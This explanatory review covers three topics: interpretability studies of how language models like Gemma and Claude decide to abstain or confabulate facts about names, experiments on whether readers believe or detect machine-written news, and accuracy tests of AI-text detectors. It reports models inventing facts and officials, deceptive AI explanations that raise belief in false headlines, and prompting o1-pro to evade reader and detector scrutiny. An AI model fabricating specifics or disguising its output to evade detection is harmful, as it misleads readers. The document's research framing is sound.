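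Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from an invented *20 Angry Men*.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a large multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state, a technique called steering. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, which sometimes declined to answer even without steering. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it decline only slightly less often, but also made it invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

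Steering also affected the copying step that Meng and colleagues had proposed. Some attention components extract facts from a name and move them to the end of the prompt, giving more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to decline to answer and also weaken its retrieval of facts.

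### How a familiar name can suppress abstention in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model with 30 million features that approximates the original, used it to map which features influenced one another, and tested the map by changing features in Claude itself.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that respond to the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activated the group directly, so Claude appears to decline to answer by default. Features for unknown names, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthened that activation. For Michael Jordan, features representing a known entity or a known answer suppressed both groups, and Claude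 answered "Basketball".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not available. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that paper. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the error runs as follows:

1. Karpathy's name activated several of the features that Jordan's had, though more weakly.
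2. These familiarity features inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
3. With abstention suppressed, Claude began an answer instead of an apology.
4. It had no title that it could reliably connect with Karpathy.
5. It gave a plausible one, a famous paper from his field.

The result is an error that falsely links a real person to a real work. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, Claude declined to answer.

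The table lists what happened when the two groups of researchers changed the features.

| Model and question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown entities | Strengthen the unknown-entity feature | Abstained almost every time |
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown entities | Stop the model from writing to that feature's direction | Far fewer abstentions |
| Claude, Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
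| Claude, Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Claude, Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Not enough to make it abstain |
| Claude, a paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" features | Invented an answer |
| Claude, a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken familiarity features substantially | Eventually abstained |

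The last row supports the first three steps of the Karpathy account, because removing the familiarity signal made Claude decline to answer. The other two steps are inferred from Claude's answer. Claude may not have stored the title of any Karpathy paper, or it may have stored one and failed to recall it, a failure that Calderon and colleagues found to be common in other models.

Under the proposed mechanism, strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made Claude abstain about Jordan. It did not, which counts against the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

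### What a base model lacks

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format. The model continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game, like text on a web page.

Gemma 2 seems to have the familiarity signal even before post-training. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained only on the base version, but the features still affected whether the chat version declined to answer. They suggest that post-training, in which Google had included examples of declining to answer, connected an existing signal to this new behaviour.

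GPT-2 had no such post-training. Even if its hidden states separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which neither study tested, it had not been trained to abstain when a name was unfamiliar. In the Cincinnati story, GPT-2 also generated the name Tom Hicks itself rather than being asked about him, and a news report would be unlikely to go on to say that the writer had never heard of him.

Post-training does not always teach a model to abstain when its internal activations indicate that a name is unfamiliar. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish assistants on famous, obscure and invented names. A probe could separate the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly before the models began to answer. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the models abstained twice and hedged once.

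### Why familiarity without knowledge is a risk

Brzezinka also checked the answers about 42 famous athletes. Under the strict standard, all five of a model's answers about an athlete had to be correct. Under the lenient standard, answers could leave things out or be cut short by the length limit, but they could not include invented major achievements.

| Parameters | Correct, strict standard | Correct, lenient standard |
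|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones about as well as the largest, so recognising a name takes a much smaller model than recalling facts about the person. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

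This gap should matter most for moderately well-known people. A model has probably stored the main facts about a very famous person, and it should tend to abstain when a name is completely unknown. A local politician or a mid-career scientist may appear on enough pages for the name to become familiar, while each vote, paper or remark appears only once or twice. A question about one of those details then combines a familiar name with a fact the model hasn't stored. This prediction follows from the Claude mechanism, but there is little evidence for it. The contrast between Karpathy and Batson comes from two prompts, and Brzezinka had no group of people between the famous and the obscure.

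The same failure can occur on questions about familiar subjects, without an obscure name. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 153 questions about obscure facts that were probably in its training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got about two thirds wrong and never abstained. All 147 of its abstentions in the full test were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It seems to have abstained because of signs that a question was about recent events, rather than because it lacked the fact.

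### How much of the behaviour these features explain

Later studies have replicated the familiarity signal but weakened the claim that single features control abstention. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than Gemma 2 2B. The feature separated known from unknown names, but no better than a simple probe did.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the original Gemma features. Strong steering worked as Ferrando and colleagues had reported, raising abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But that steering added a change about twice as large as the hidden state, pushing the feature far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text. When Che and Li set the unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, statistically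 indistinguishable from no change.

They also paired questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from an unknown question into its known partner reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

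Another of their experiments compared questions that used an entity's common name with questions that used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The state at the end of the name contains the information needed to answer, consistent with Meng and colleagues' result, but the known-entity feature carries almost none of it.

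Che and Li tested a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference between known and unknown names across the whole hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, another assistant. Copying a value along this direction did better than the narrower measure, reproducing 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%. The signal can therefore trigger abstention, but other mechanisms in Llama can apparently produce it too. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% of the difference and removal eliminated 61%.

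A signal that detects invented names can be useless for preventing fabrication. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's activations separated real from fake entities perfectly, but steering along it made fabrication worse because it strengthened a tendency to copy the name into the answer. All four models studied showed this gap between detection and steering, even before post-training.

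Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude seems to abstain by default unless familiarity suppresses that response, but this may not be typical either. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten other models on questions that had no answer or lacked the information needed to find one. It compared the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. Components in earlier layers favoured answering, while later ones favoured abstaining, often too weakly to outweigh them. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The two studies used different methods and questions, so Claude and these models may differ less than the results suggest.

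Getting a model to begin an abstention also doesn't ensure that it will abstain. Kazei could make Qwen3-1.7B start nearly all of its wrong answers with the opening words of an abstention, but only about a third of those replies ended as one, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state worked equally well, which suggests that changing the hidden state affected little beyond how the reply began.

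Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Che and Li's figures of 12% and 5% measure something different, but they also leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

It is also unclear whether fabrication has a distinct internal signature. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted directions associated with invented facts and used them to change models' behaviour. Kazei searched Qwen3-1.7B for a concentrated feature of this kind and found none. That model seemed to fabricate through the same process it ordinarily uses to answer, but without the fact it needed.

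## Experiments on whether readers notice and believe generated news

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that a name is unfamiliar, but readers see only the finished text. Experiments have measured four responses to generated news. A person who read the Cincinnati story could judge it credible, guess that a human wrote it, believe that Tom Hicks was the Energy Secretary, or change their opinion about transporting nuclear material. A reader could have some of these responses without the others. For example, someone could correctly guess that a machine wrote the story and still believe the claim about Hicks, because machines also write true sentences.

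### How credible readers found GPT-2's stories

The main evidence on GPT-2 comes from three experiments reported in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020). Sarah Kreps is a professor of government at Cornell University. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the group early access to the model.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 continued the opening of a *New York Times* report in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested against the US seizure of a cargo ship. Solaiman and colleagues report that a person then picked the best two to four stories from each batch of 20 to 25. The study's *Appendix* (2020) lists bad grammar, factual errors such as a wrong title for a named person, and drifting off topic as grounds for rejecting a story. About 500 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks,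 took part for each model size. Each read one story and rated its credibility.

OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's. About one reader in six therefore doubted a genuine report, which is a useful baseline for the GPT-2 result. Solaiman and colleagues later gave figures of about 66% for the model with 355 million parameters and about 75% for the two larger models, whose ratings were statistically similar to the real article's.

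The stories picked as the best still contained invented officials. The *Times* named the ambassador as Kim Song only after the sentences that GPT-2 received. The four stories from the largest model name four other envoys: Hwang Jang-yop, Ri Tong Il, Kang Chol-hwan and "Vice Ambassador John R. Yang". One also quotes Jenny Townshend, "assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific", but nobody of that name has held that office. The *Appendix* gives another example of an error that should have ruled a story out. That story made Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, the chairman of a committee that does not exist, yet it is among the texts listed as shown to readers.

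The best-known scores come from the third experiment, in October 2019, which had no human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed advertising lines and unfinished endings. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10, which amounts to

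credibility score = believability + accuracy + clarity − 2

A reader who answered "somewhat" to all three questions would give a score of 7.

| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not. The 774-million-parameter model was already public, so OpenAI's decision in November 2019 about releasing the largest model depended on how much risk it would add. OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it "more inclined to release" the model.

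The mean score is a weak basis for that decision, because a propagandist would publish the best stories and discard the rest. Solaiman and colleagues note that the largest model's advantage was mainly in its best output. Nineteen of its readers gave full marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model, although a gap that small could easily be chance. The experiment tested the models one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random. It included no real article, so the 6.91 can't be compared with a score for a real *New York Times* story.

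The participants were also more educated than Americans in general. In the third experiment, between 58% and 64% had a college degree, compared with about a third of the population. Kreps and McCain expected educated readers to be better at spotting errors. If they are, the public would find GPT-2's text more credible than these scores suggest. In their second experiment, participants with degrees were generally less credulous than those without, which supports that expectation.

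### Guessing who wrote an article

None of the participants whose comments Kreps and McCain reviewed said that a story had no human author, but the survey had not asked about authorship. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested whether readers could tell when a news article was written by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser and had models of several sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best by hand.

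For each model, about 80 people in the US then read a mix of human and machine articles and said whether a person or a machine had probably written each one. The researchers left out "I don't know" answers and calculated the percentage of the remaining answers that were correct. Guessing would score 50% on average.

Another group read articles from a small model made deliberately bad by giving it no context and having it choose words more randomly. These readers were right 86% of the time, which shows that participants were paying attention. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest ordinary model, with 125 million parameters, and 52% for GPT-3, with 175 billion. Articles of about 500 words gave readers more evidence, but accuracy was similar, at 88% for the bad model and 52% for GPT-3.

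Some articles fooled people far more than others. Only 12% of answers correctly identified GPT-3's report on a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written, though the quiz did not ask whether readers believed it. The report wrongly said that the church had split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Evangelical United Brethren actually merged with the Methodist Church that year to create the United Methodist Church. The researchers suggest that factual errors can reveal a machine author, but only a reader who knew some church history could catch this one.

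Training readers had mixed results. Ippolito and colleagues, as summarised by Solaiman and colleagues, found that Mechanical Turk workers performed at about chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better. They also found that text from top-k sampling, the method OpenAI used for its published GPT-2 samples, was harder to identify than text from less restricted sampling. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) reports that, with GPT-3, Clark and colleagues raised accuracy only to 55% by giving readers instructions, annotated examples or comparisons.

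### Readers who use language models often

Most people still do poorly at telling machine-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists many experiments with results near chance, including one with 600 Mechanical Turk workers. Professional knowledge of the subject seems to help little. In one of the reviewed studies, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In another, eight spine-surgery faculty and fellows could not tell which applicants' personal statements a machine had written.

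Experience with language models may matter more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles, guess whether a person or a model wrote each one, and explain their guesses. Half the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and the Associated Press. A model wrote the other half, using the same titles, subtitles and approximate lengths.

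In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human-written ones as machine-written. They were still confident, rating their certainty at 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used language models for writing, and who had received no training for the task, identified 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written ones.

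These five readers then read four more batches. In one, a model had paraphrased the articles. In another, OpenAI's o1-pro had written them with instructions to avoid the clues that the readers had described, which Russell and colleagues call humanization. The table gives the share of machine-written articles that the readers identified.

| Machine-written articles | Majority vote of five | Lowest individual | Highest individual |
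|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The readers' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 human and machine-written articles. Voting accounts for much of that accuracy, because the readers noticed different things and seldom made the same mistake. Individually, they missed an average of 13% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones, an error rate of about 9%. One reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and failed completely once o1-pro used them.

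Five readers are too few to estimate how common this skill is. After one frequent ChatGPT user did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which is good evidence that the background predicts the skill, but it doesn't prove that using ChatGPT produces it, since people who edit for a living may read more closely. The newest model they tested dates from December 2024, and readers may find text from 2026 models harder to recognise.

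### Judging truth separately from authorship

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) gave participants one slider for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake, because "real or fake" can refer to either the author or the facts. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on texts from six models and found no significant difference between machine and human texts on either scale. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged both authorship and authenticity more accurately.

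The finding of no difference is weaker than the number of judgments suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, which leaves roughly 46 judgments of human writing if all texts appeared equally often. The paper also reports a minimum of five texts per participant, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the reported total. Loth and colleagues checked the machine-written texts for factual consistency to measure reactions to style, so their results don't show whether readers notice fabrications.

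*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports accuracy separately for true and false machine-written items.

| Machine-written item | Authorship guessed correctly | Truth judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| Fake | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Participants distinguished true items from fake ones well above chance, but their accuracy in guessing whether a human or a machine wrote them averaged close to 50%. They tended to attribute true items to humans and fake ones to machines, which suggests that they treated apparent falsehood as a sign of machine authorship. This approach fails when a machine writes something true. It could also fail when a machine invents something plausible, because a reader who sees nothing wrong with the facts has no reason to suspect a machine wrote them.

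People can also be good at recognising short falsehoods, whether a person or a model wrote them. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) summarises an experiment by Spitale and colleagues with 697 people in five countries. Participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 at recognising those by a model. The difference was statistically significant but small. Another study in the same summary found the reverse, with readers rating machine-written fake news as less accurate than human-written fake news.

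### Whether names, figures and quotations raise belief

Some of the Cornell participants said they trusted GPT-2's stories because they were detailed. Asked what they had in mind when rating a story, one wrote "Specifics and quotes", and another wrote that it had details and was about an actual place. One reasonably wondered whether the ambassador's name was correct, and others complained that a story had no dates or sources. Solaiman and colleagues report that many participants noticed inaccuracies but explained them away, still citing the story's plausibility. Kreps and McCain also write in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers could spot factual errors and still conclude that a story was authentic.

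These comments are suggestive, but people wrote them after giving their ratings and may have been justifying an impression formed for other reasons. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an analysis by Zhou and colleagues which found that machine-written misinformation tends to add detail. The survey describes this detail as making the misinformation more credible, but its effect on readers needs to be tested separately.

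*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) comes closer because it measured belief in particular headlines. People saw true and false headlines with explanations from a language model. One false headline said that Michelle Obama thought she and her husband deserved appointments to the Supreme Court. The deceptive explanation called it true and quoted a remark she had supposedly made at a Democratic fundraiser in January. The study found that deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could increase belief in misinformation. But such an explanation also contains a verdict and an argument, so people may not have been persuaded by specifics such as the place, month and quotation.

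None of these studies compared a story containing invented specifics with the same story without them, so the common view that such details make a story more believable is plausible but largely untested. A direct test would give one group the Cincinnati story with Tom Hicks in it and another group the same story with an unnamed official, then ask both whether the theft happened.

There is better evidence that small errors are harder to notice than large ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine, slightly hallucinated and heavily hallucinated answers to questions. Participants rated the genuine answers most truthful and the heavily hallucinated ones least truthful, and their likes and shares followed the same order. The same pattern probably applies to news, although the experiment used questions and answers.

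Invented specifics can instead help experienced readers recognize generated news. Readers mentioned quotations in 22% of the explanations that Russell and colleagues collected. One reader noticed that every expert in a GPT-4o article sounded alike and too much like the surrounding text. Names were another clue, since 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones included an Emily or a Sarah, though only one of the five readers noticed this. The humanized articles from o1-pro often named real people relevant to the subject, which removed that clue, but they used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." more than human writers do.

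These readers recognised quotations by their tone and did not look up the speakers. Russell and colleagues reported that factual accuracy was not an important clue for these readers and did not investigate it further.

### Labels and warnings

In the second Cornell experiment, 1,506 people read about a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. Some read an original story from *HuffPost*, the Associated Press or Fox News, some read a GPT-2 continuation of the original's first sentence, and others read the same continuation under a disclaimer. The disclaimer said that the article "might contain false or misleading information" and mentioned AI-generated content as one possible problem. GPT-2's version of the *HuffPost* story described Eric Holder as Attorney General, though he had left that office in 2015, three years before the caravan.

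The disclaimer made Democrats more doubtful of a story than Republicans, and people who read news online every day more doubtful than those who read it less often. No group saw a real article with the disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped people tell true stories from false ones or just made them suspicious of every story.

Nahar and colleagues warned some participants that answers might be inaccurate and gave others no warning. The warning helped people detect hallucinated answers without significantly lowering how truthful they found the genuine ones. This is the most encouraging result on warnings, although participants had been asked to rate accuracy and were probably more alert than someone scrolling through a news feed.

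A label that only identifies a text as AI-generated helps readers less, because it applies equally to accurate and inaccurate articles. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on articles about universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. Some participants read a one-sided article and others read one that gave both sides. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy, which is a drawback when the article is correct, but had limited other effects.

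### Changing an opinion

After reading about the migrant caravan, participants in the second Cornell experiment said whether they wanted more or less immigration and whether they favoured a wall on the Mexican border. Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever version they had read. Kreps and colleagues concluded that reading the text did little to change policy views.

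The experiment could have missed a modest change. About 167 people read each of the nine versions. For a yes-or-no question, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is as much as 11 percentage points, and combining the three political versions reduces it only to about 6. Participants also read only one story, on a subject most Americans already had firm opinions about.

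Machine-written text can change opinions in other settings. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which messages from language models shifted attitudes to policy, and another in which GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponent. Those texts were meant to persuade, while GPT-2's stories imitated news reports and sometimes drifted off topic. For example, its version of the Associated Press story puts a former Greek prime minister's surname beside a statement of confidence in the USA.

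Kreps and McCain also argue that a disinformation campaign can succeed without changing anyone's mind. They write that the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election wanted to entrench existing attitudes, and that a flood of dubious stories might make people stop paying attention to news altogether. Their experiments could not test either effect, because each participant read one story and answered the questions straight away.

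## Tests of tools that identify machine-written text

Most readers identify machine-written news little better than chance, so researchers and companies have built programs to detect it. This task, called provenance detection, means deciding whether a machine wrote a text, whether or not the text is true. Much of the early work came in 2019, in response to GPT-2 and similar models.

### GLTR and the rank of each word

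Top-k sampling leaves a trace because the program never chooses a very unlikely token. With k set to 40, every token that GPT-2 added to the Cincinnati story was among the 40 it ranked most likely at that point. People use unlikely words more often. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built GLTR, a tool that makes this difference visible. At each position in a text, it uses a small version of GPT-2 to rank the whole vocabulary, then looks up the rank of the word that appears there. It colors words in the top 10 green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and all others purple. The generated part of GPT-2's report about unicorns had no purple words and very few red ones. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had many more.

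Gehrmann and colleagues tested the method on 50 articles from each of six sources. The human text came from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. The machine text came from GPT-2 under two sampling settings and from Heliograf, a *Washington Post* program that covers local sports results and elections for governor. They trained simple classifiers on four sources at a time and tested them on the other two. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given only the share of words in each colour band scored 0.87, and one given the words themselves scored 0.63.

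The tool also helped people. In one experiment, 35 students judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial and then judged five with them. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the coloured texts always came second. Three in five texts were machine-written, so a student who called every text machine-written would have scored 60%.

GLTR's colours show how predictable each word is, which can mislead readers about whether a claim is true. Each token of "Tom Hicks" was among GPT-2's top 40 predictions, so GLTR would probably colour the name green or yellow. It might colour an obscure official's name purple even when the name is correct.

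### Grover, a generator used as its own detector

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built a news generator called Grover and then turned it into a detector. Grover has the same design as GPT-2, and its largest version also has 1.5 billion parameters. Its training data, RealNews, is 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, collected between December 2016 and March 2019. Grover writes articles to match a given headline, date and website name.

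Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 articles of each of four kinds, with three workers per article. They rated Grover's imitations of reputable news below real articles from reputable sources. But when Grover wrote new versions of articles from propaganda sites, the average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the ratings mainly reflect style and do not show that readers believed Grover's claims.

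To make the detector, Zellers and colleagues added a final layer that labels an article as written by a human or a machine. They trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 more, also split evenly. The table gives the share of articles that each detector labelled correctly.

| Detector | Parameters | Text from the largest Grover | Text from the smallest Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
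| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 88.0% |
| BERT, a model that fills in missing words | 340 million | 68.0% | 93.7% |
| FastText, which counts words and phrases | 11 million | 63.8% | 70.0% |

Zellers and colleagues summarise the result as 92% for Grover against 73% for the best alternative, although their detailed results give 70.1% for the latter. Size accounts for much of the gap, because the largest Grover had about four times as many parameters as any rival. When both had 355 million parameters, Grover still beat GPT-2 by 9.4 percentage points.

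"Defending Against Neural Fake News" attributes Grover's remaining advantage to its ability to identify which words its own sampling cuts off. Suppose the generator uses nucleus sampling and keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 96% of the probability. If human word choices followed Grover's probabilities, each token in a human article would have a 96% chance of falling within the kept set. The chance that all 200 tokens of an article did so would be 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. In a generated article, every token does. A detector with different probabilities locates the cut-off less accurately.

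Detection also depended on which generators' articles the detector was trained on. With few articles by the largest Grover, its accuracy was around 50%, and adding articles by a smaller Grover raised it to around 78%.

### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released a detector with the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. To build it, OpenAI took RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and trained it further to tell the full GPT-2 model's output from WebText pages. Solaiman and colleagues report an accuracy of about 95% on 5,000 WebText passages and 5,000 GPT-2 passages, each 510 tokens long. Accuracy passed 90% once passages reached roughly 70 English words, so the Cincinnati story was long enough to classify.

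Detection accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method. A detector trained on top-k output from the full model was right about 99% of the time on other top-k output, but only about half the time on text sampled from the whole vocabulary. Training on nucleus samples gave accuracies of 94% to 97% across all the sampling methods and model sizes tested. Even a simple program that counted words and word pairs, trained on OpenAI's public dataset of GPT-2 output, identified the full model's top-k text with 93% accuracy. Top-k text is therefore relatively easy for programs to identify, although Ippolito and colleagues found it the hardest kind for people.

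OpenAI judged 95% "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection". It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata such as how long a text took to write or how many accounts share an internet address.

### Why 95% is not enough

The tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, but real collections are rarely so balanced. Suppose machines wrote 1,000 of 100,000 articles, and a tool is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 950 of the machine-written articles and 4,950 of the 99,000 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. In general,

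share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of texts that machines wrote, s is the share of those that the tool flags, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that it flags.

| Accuracy on both kinds | Machine-written articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 99% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
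| 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 99% |

This arithmetic fits OpenAI's view in August 2019 that a deployed detection system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Existing methods then reached only the low to mid-90s. The required accuracy falls as machine-written text becomes more common. If machines wrote 20,000 of the 100,000 articles, 83% of the articles flagged by the 95%-accurate tool would be machine-written.

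When machine-written text is rare, the false-positive rate matters more than the share of machine text caught. Solaiman and colleagues describe tests in which Grover recognised only a small percentage of extremist text from specially trained versions of GPT-2, but almost never flagged human writing. They argue that flags on even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network can be reasonable grounds to suspect that the network uses a language model. Such a detector would be a poor way to check any single post.

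### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors now make far fewer errors on ordinary text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, using news, reviews, blogs, novels and résumés. In a 2025 summary, the University of Chicago's BFI reports near-zero error rates for Pangram and says the open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that all three commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

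The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test with 495 human passages. According to the technology site The Decoder, the passages came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. The three tools missed at most 0.7% of text that models had written from simple prompts, but missed more when the models imitated a particular author.

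No false flags in 495 passages is a good result, but it doesn't establish the accuracy that OpenAI asked for. A tool with a false-positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 590 of the 99,000 human articles in the example above. *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero, but it checked only 200 human texts.

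Detectors can also disagree about the same articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 as human and 10 of the other 500 as AI, so the tools agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Nobody knew whether a person or a machine had written each article, so the comparison can't show which tool was right.

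### New models and rewritten text

A detector's accuracy can fall sharply when a new model appears. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors and set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. One trained only on the same company's earlier models usually did well too, but failed badly on GPT-5 and on Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

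| Share of rewrites caught | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same model | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Detector trained on the company's earlier models | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Pangram | 93.5% | 20.2% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Detectors failed where a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessors. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models also failed on the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites. OpenAI's 2019 detector caught a median of 0.1% across the 23 models, but flagged 1% of human abstracts, so it was useless for this purpose.

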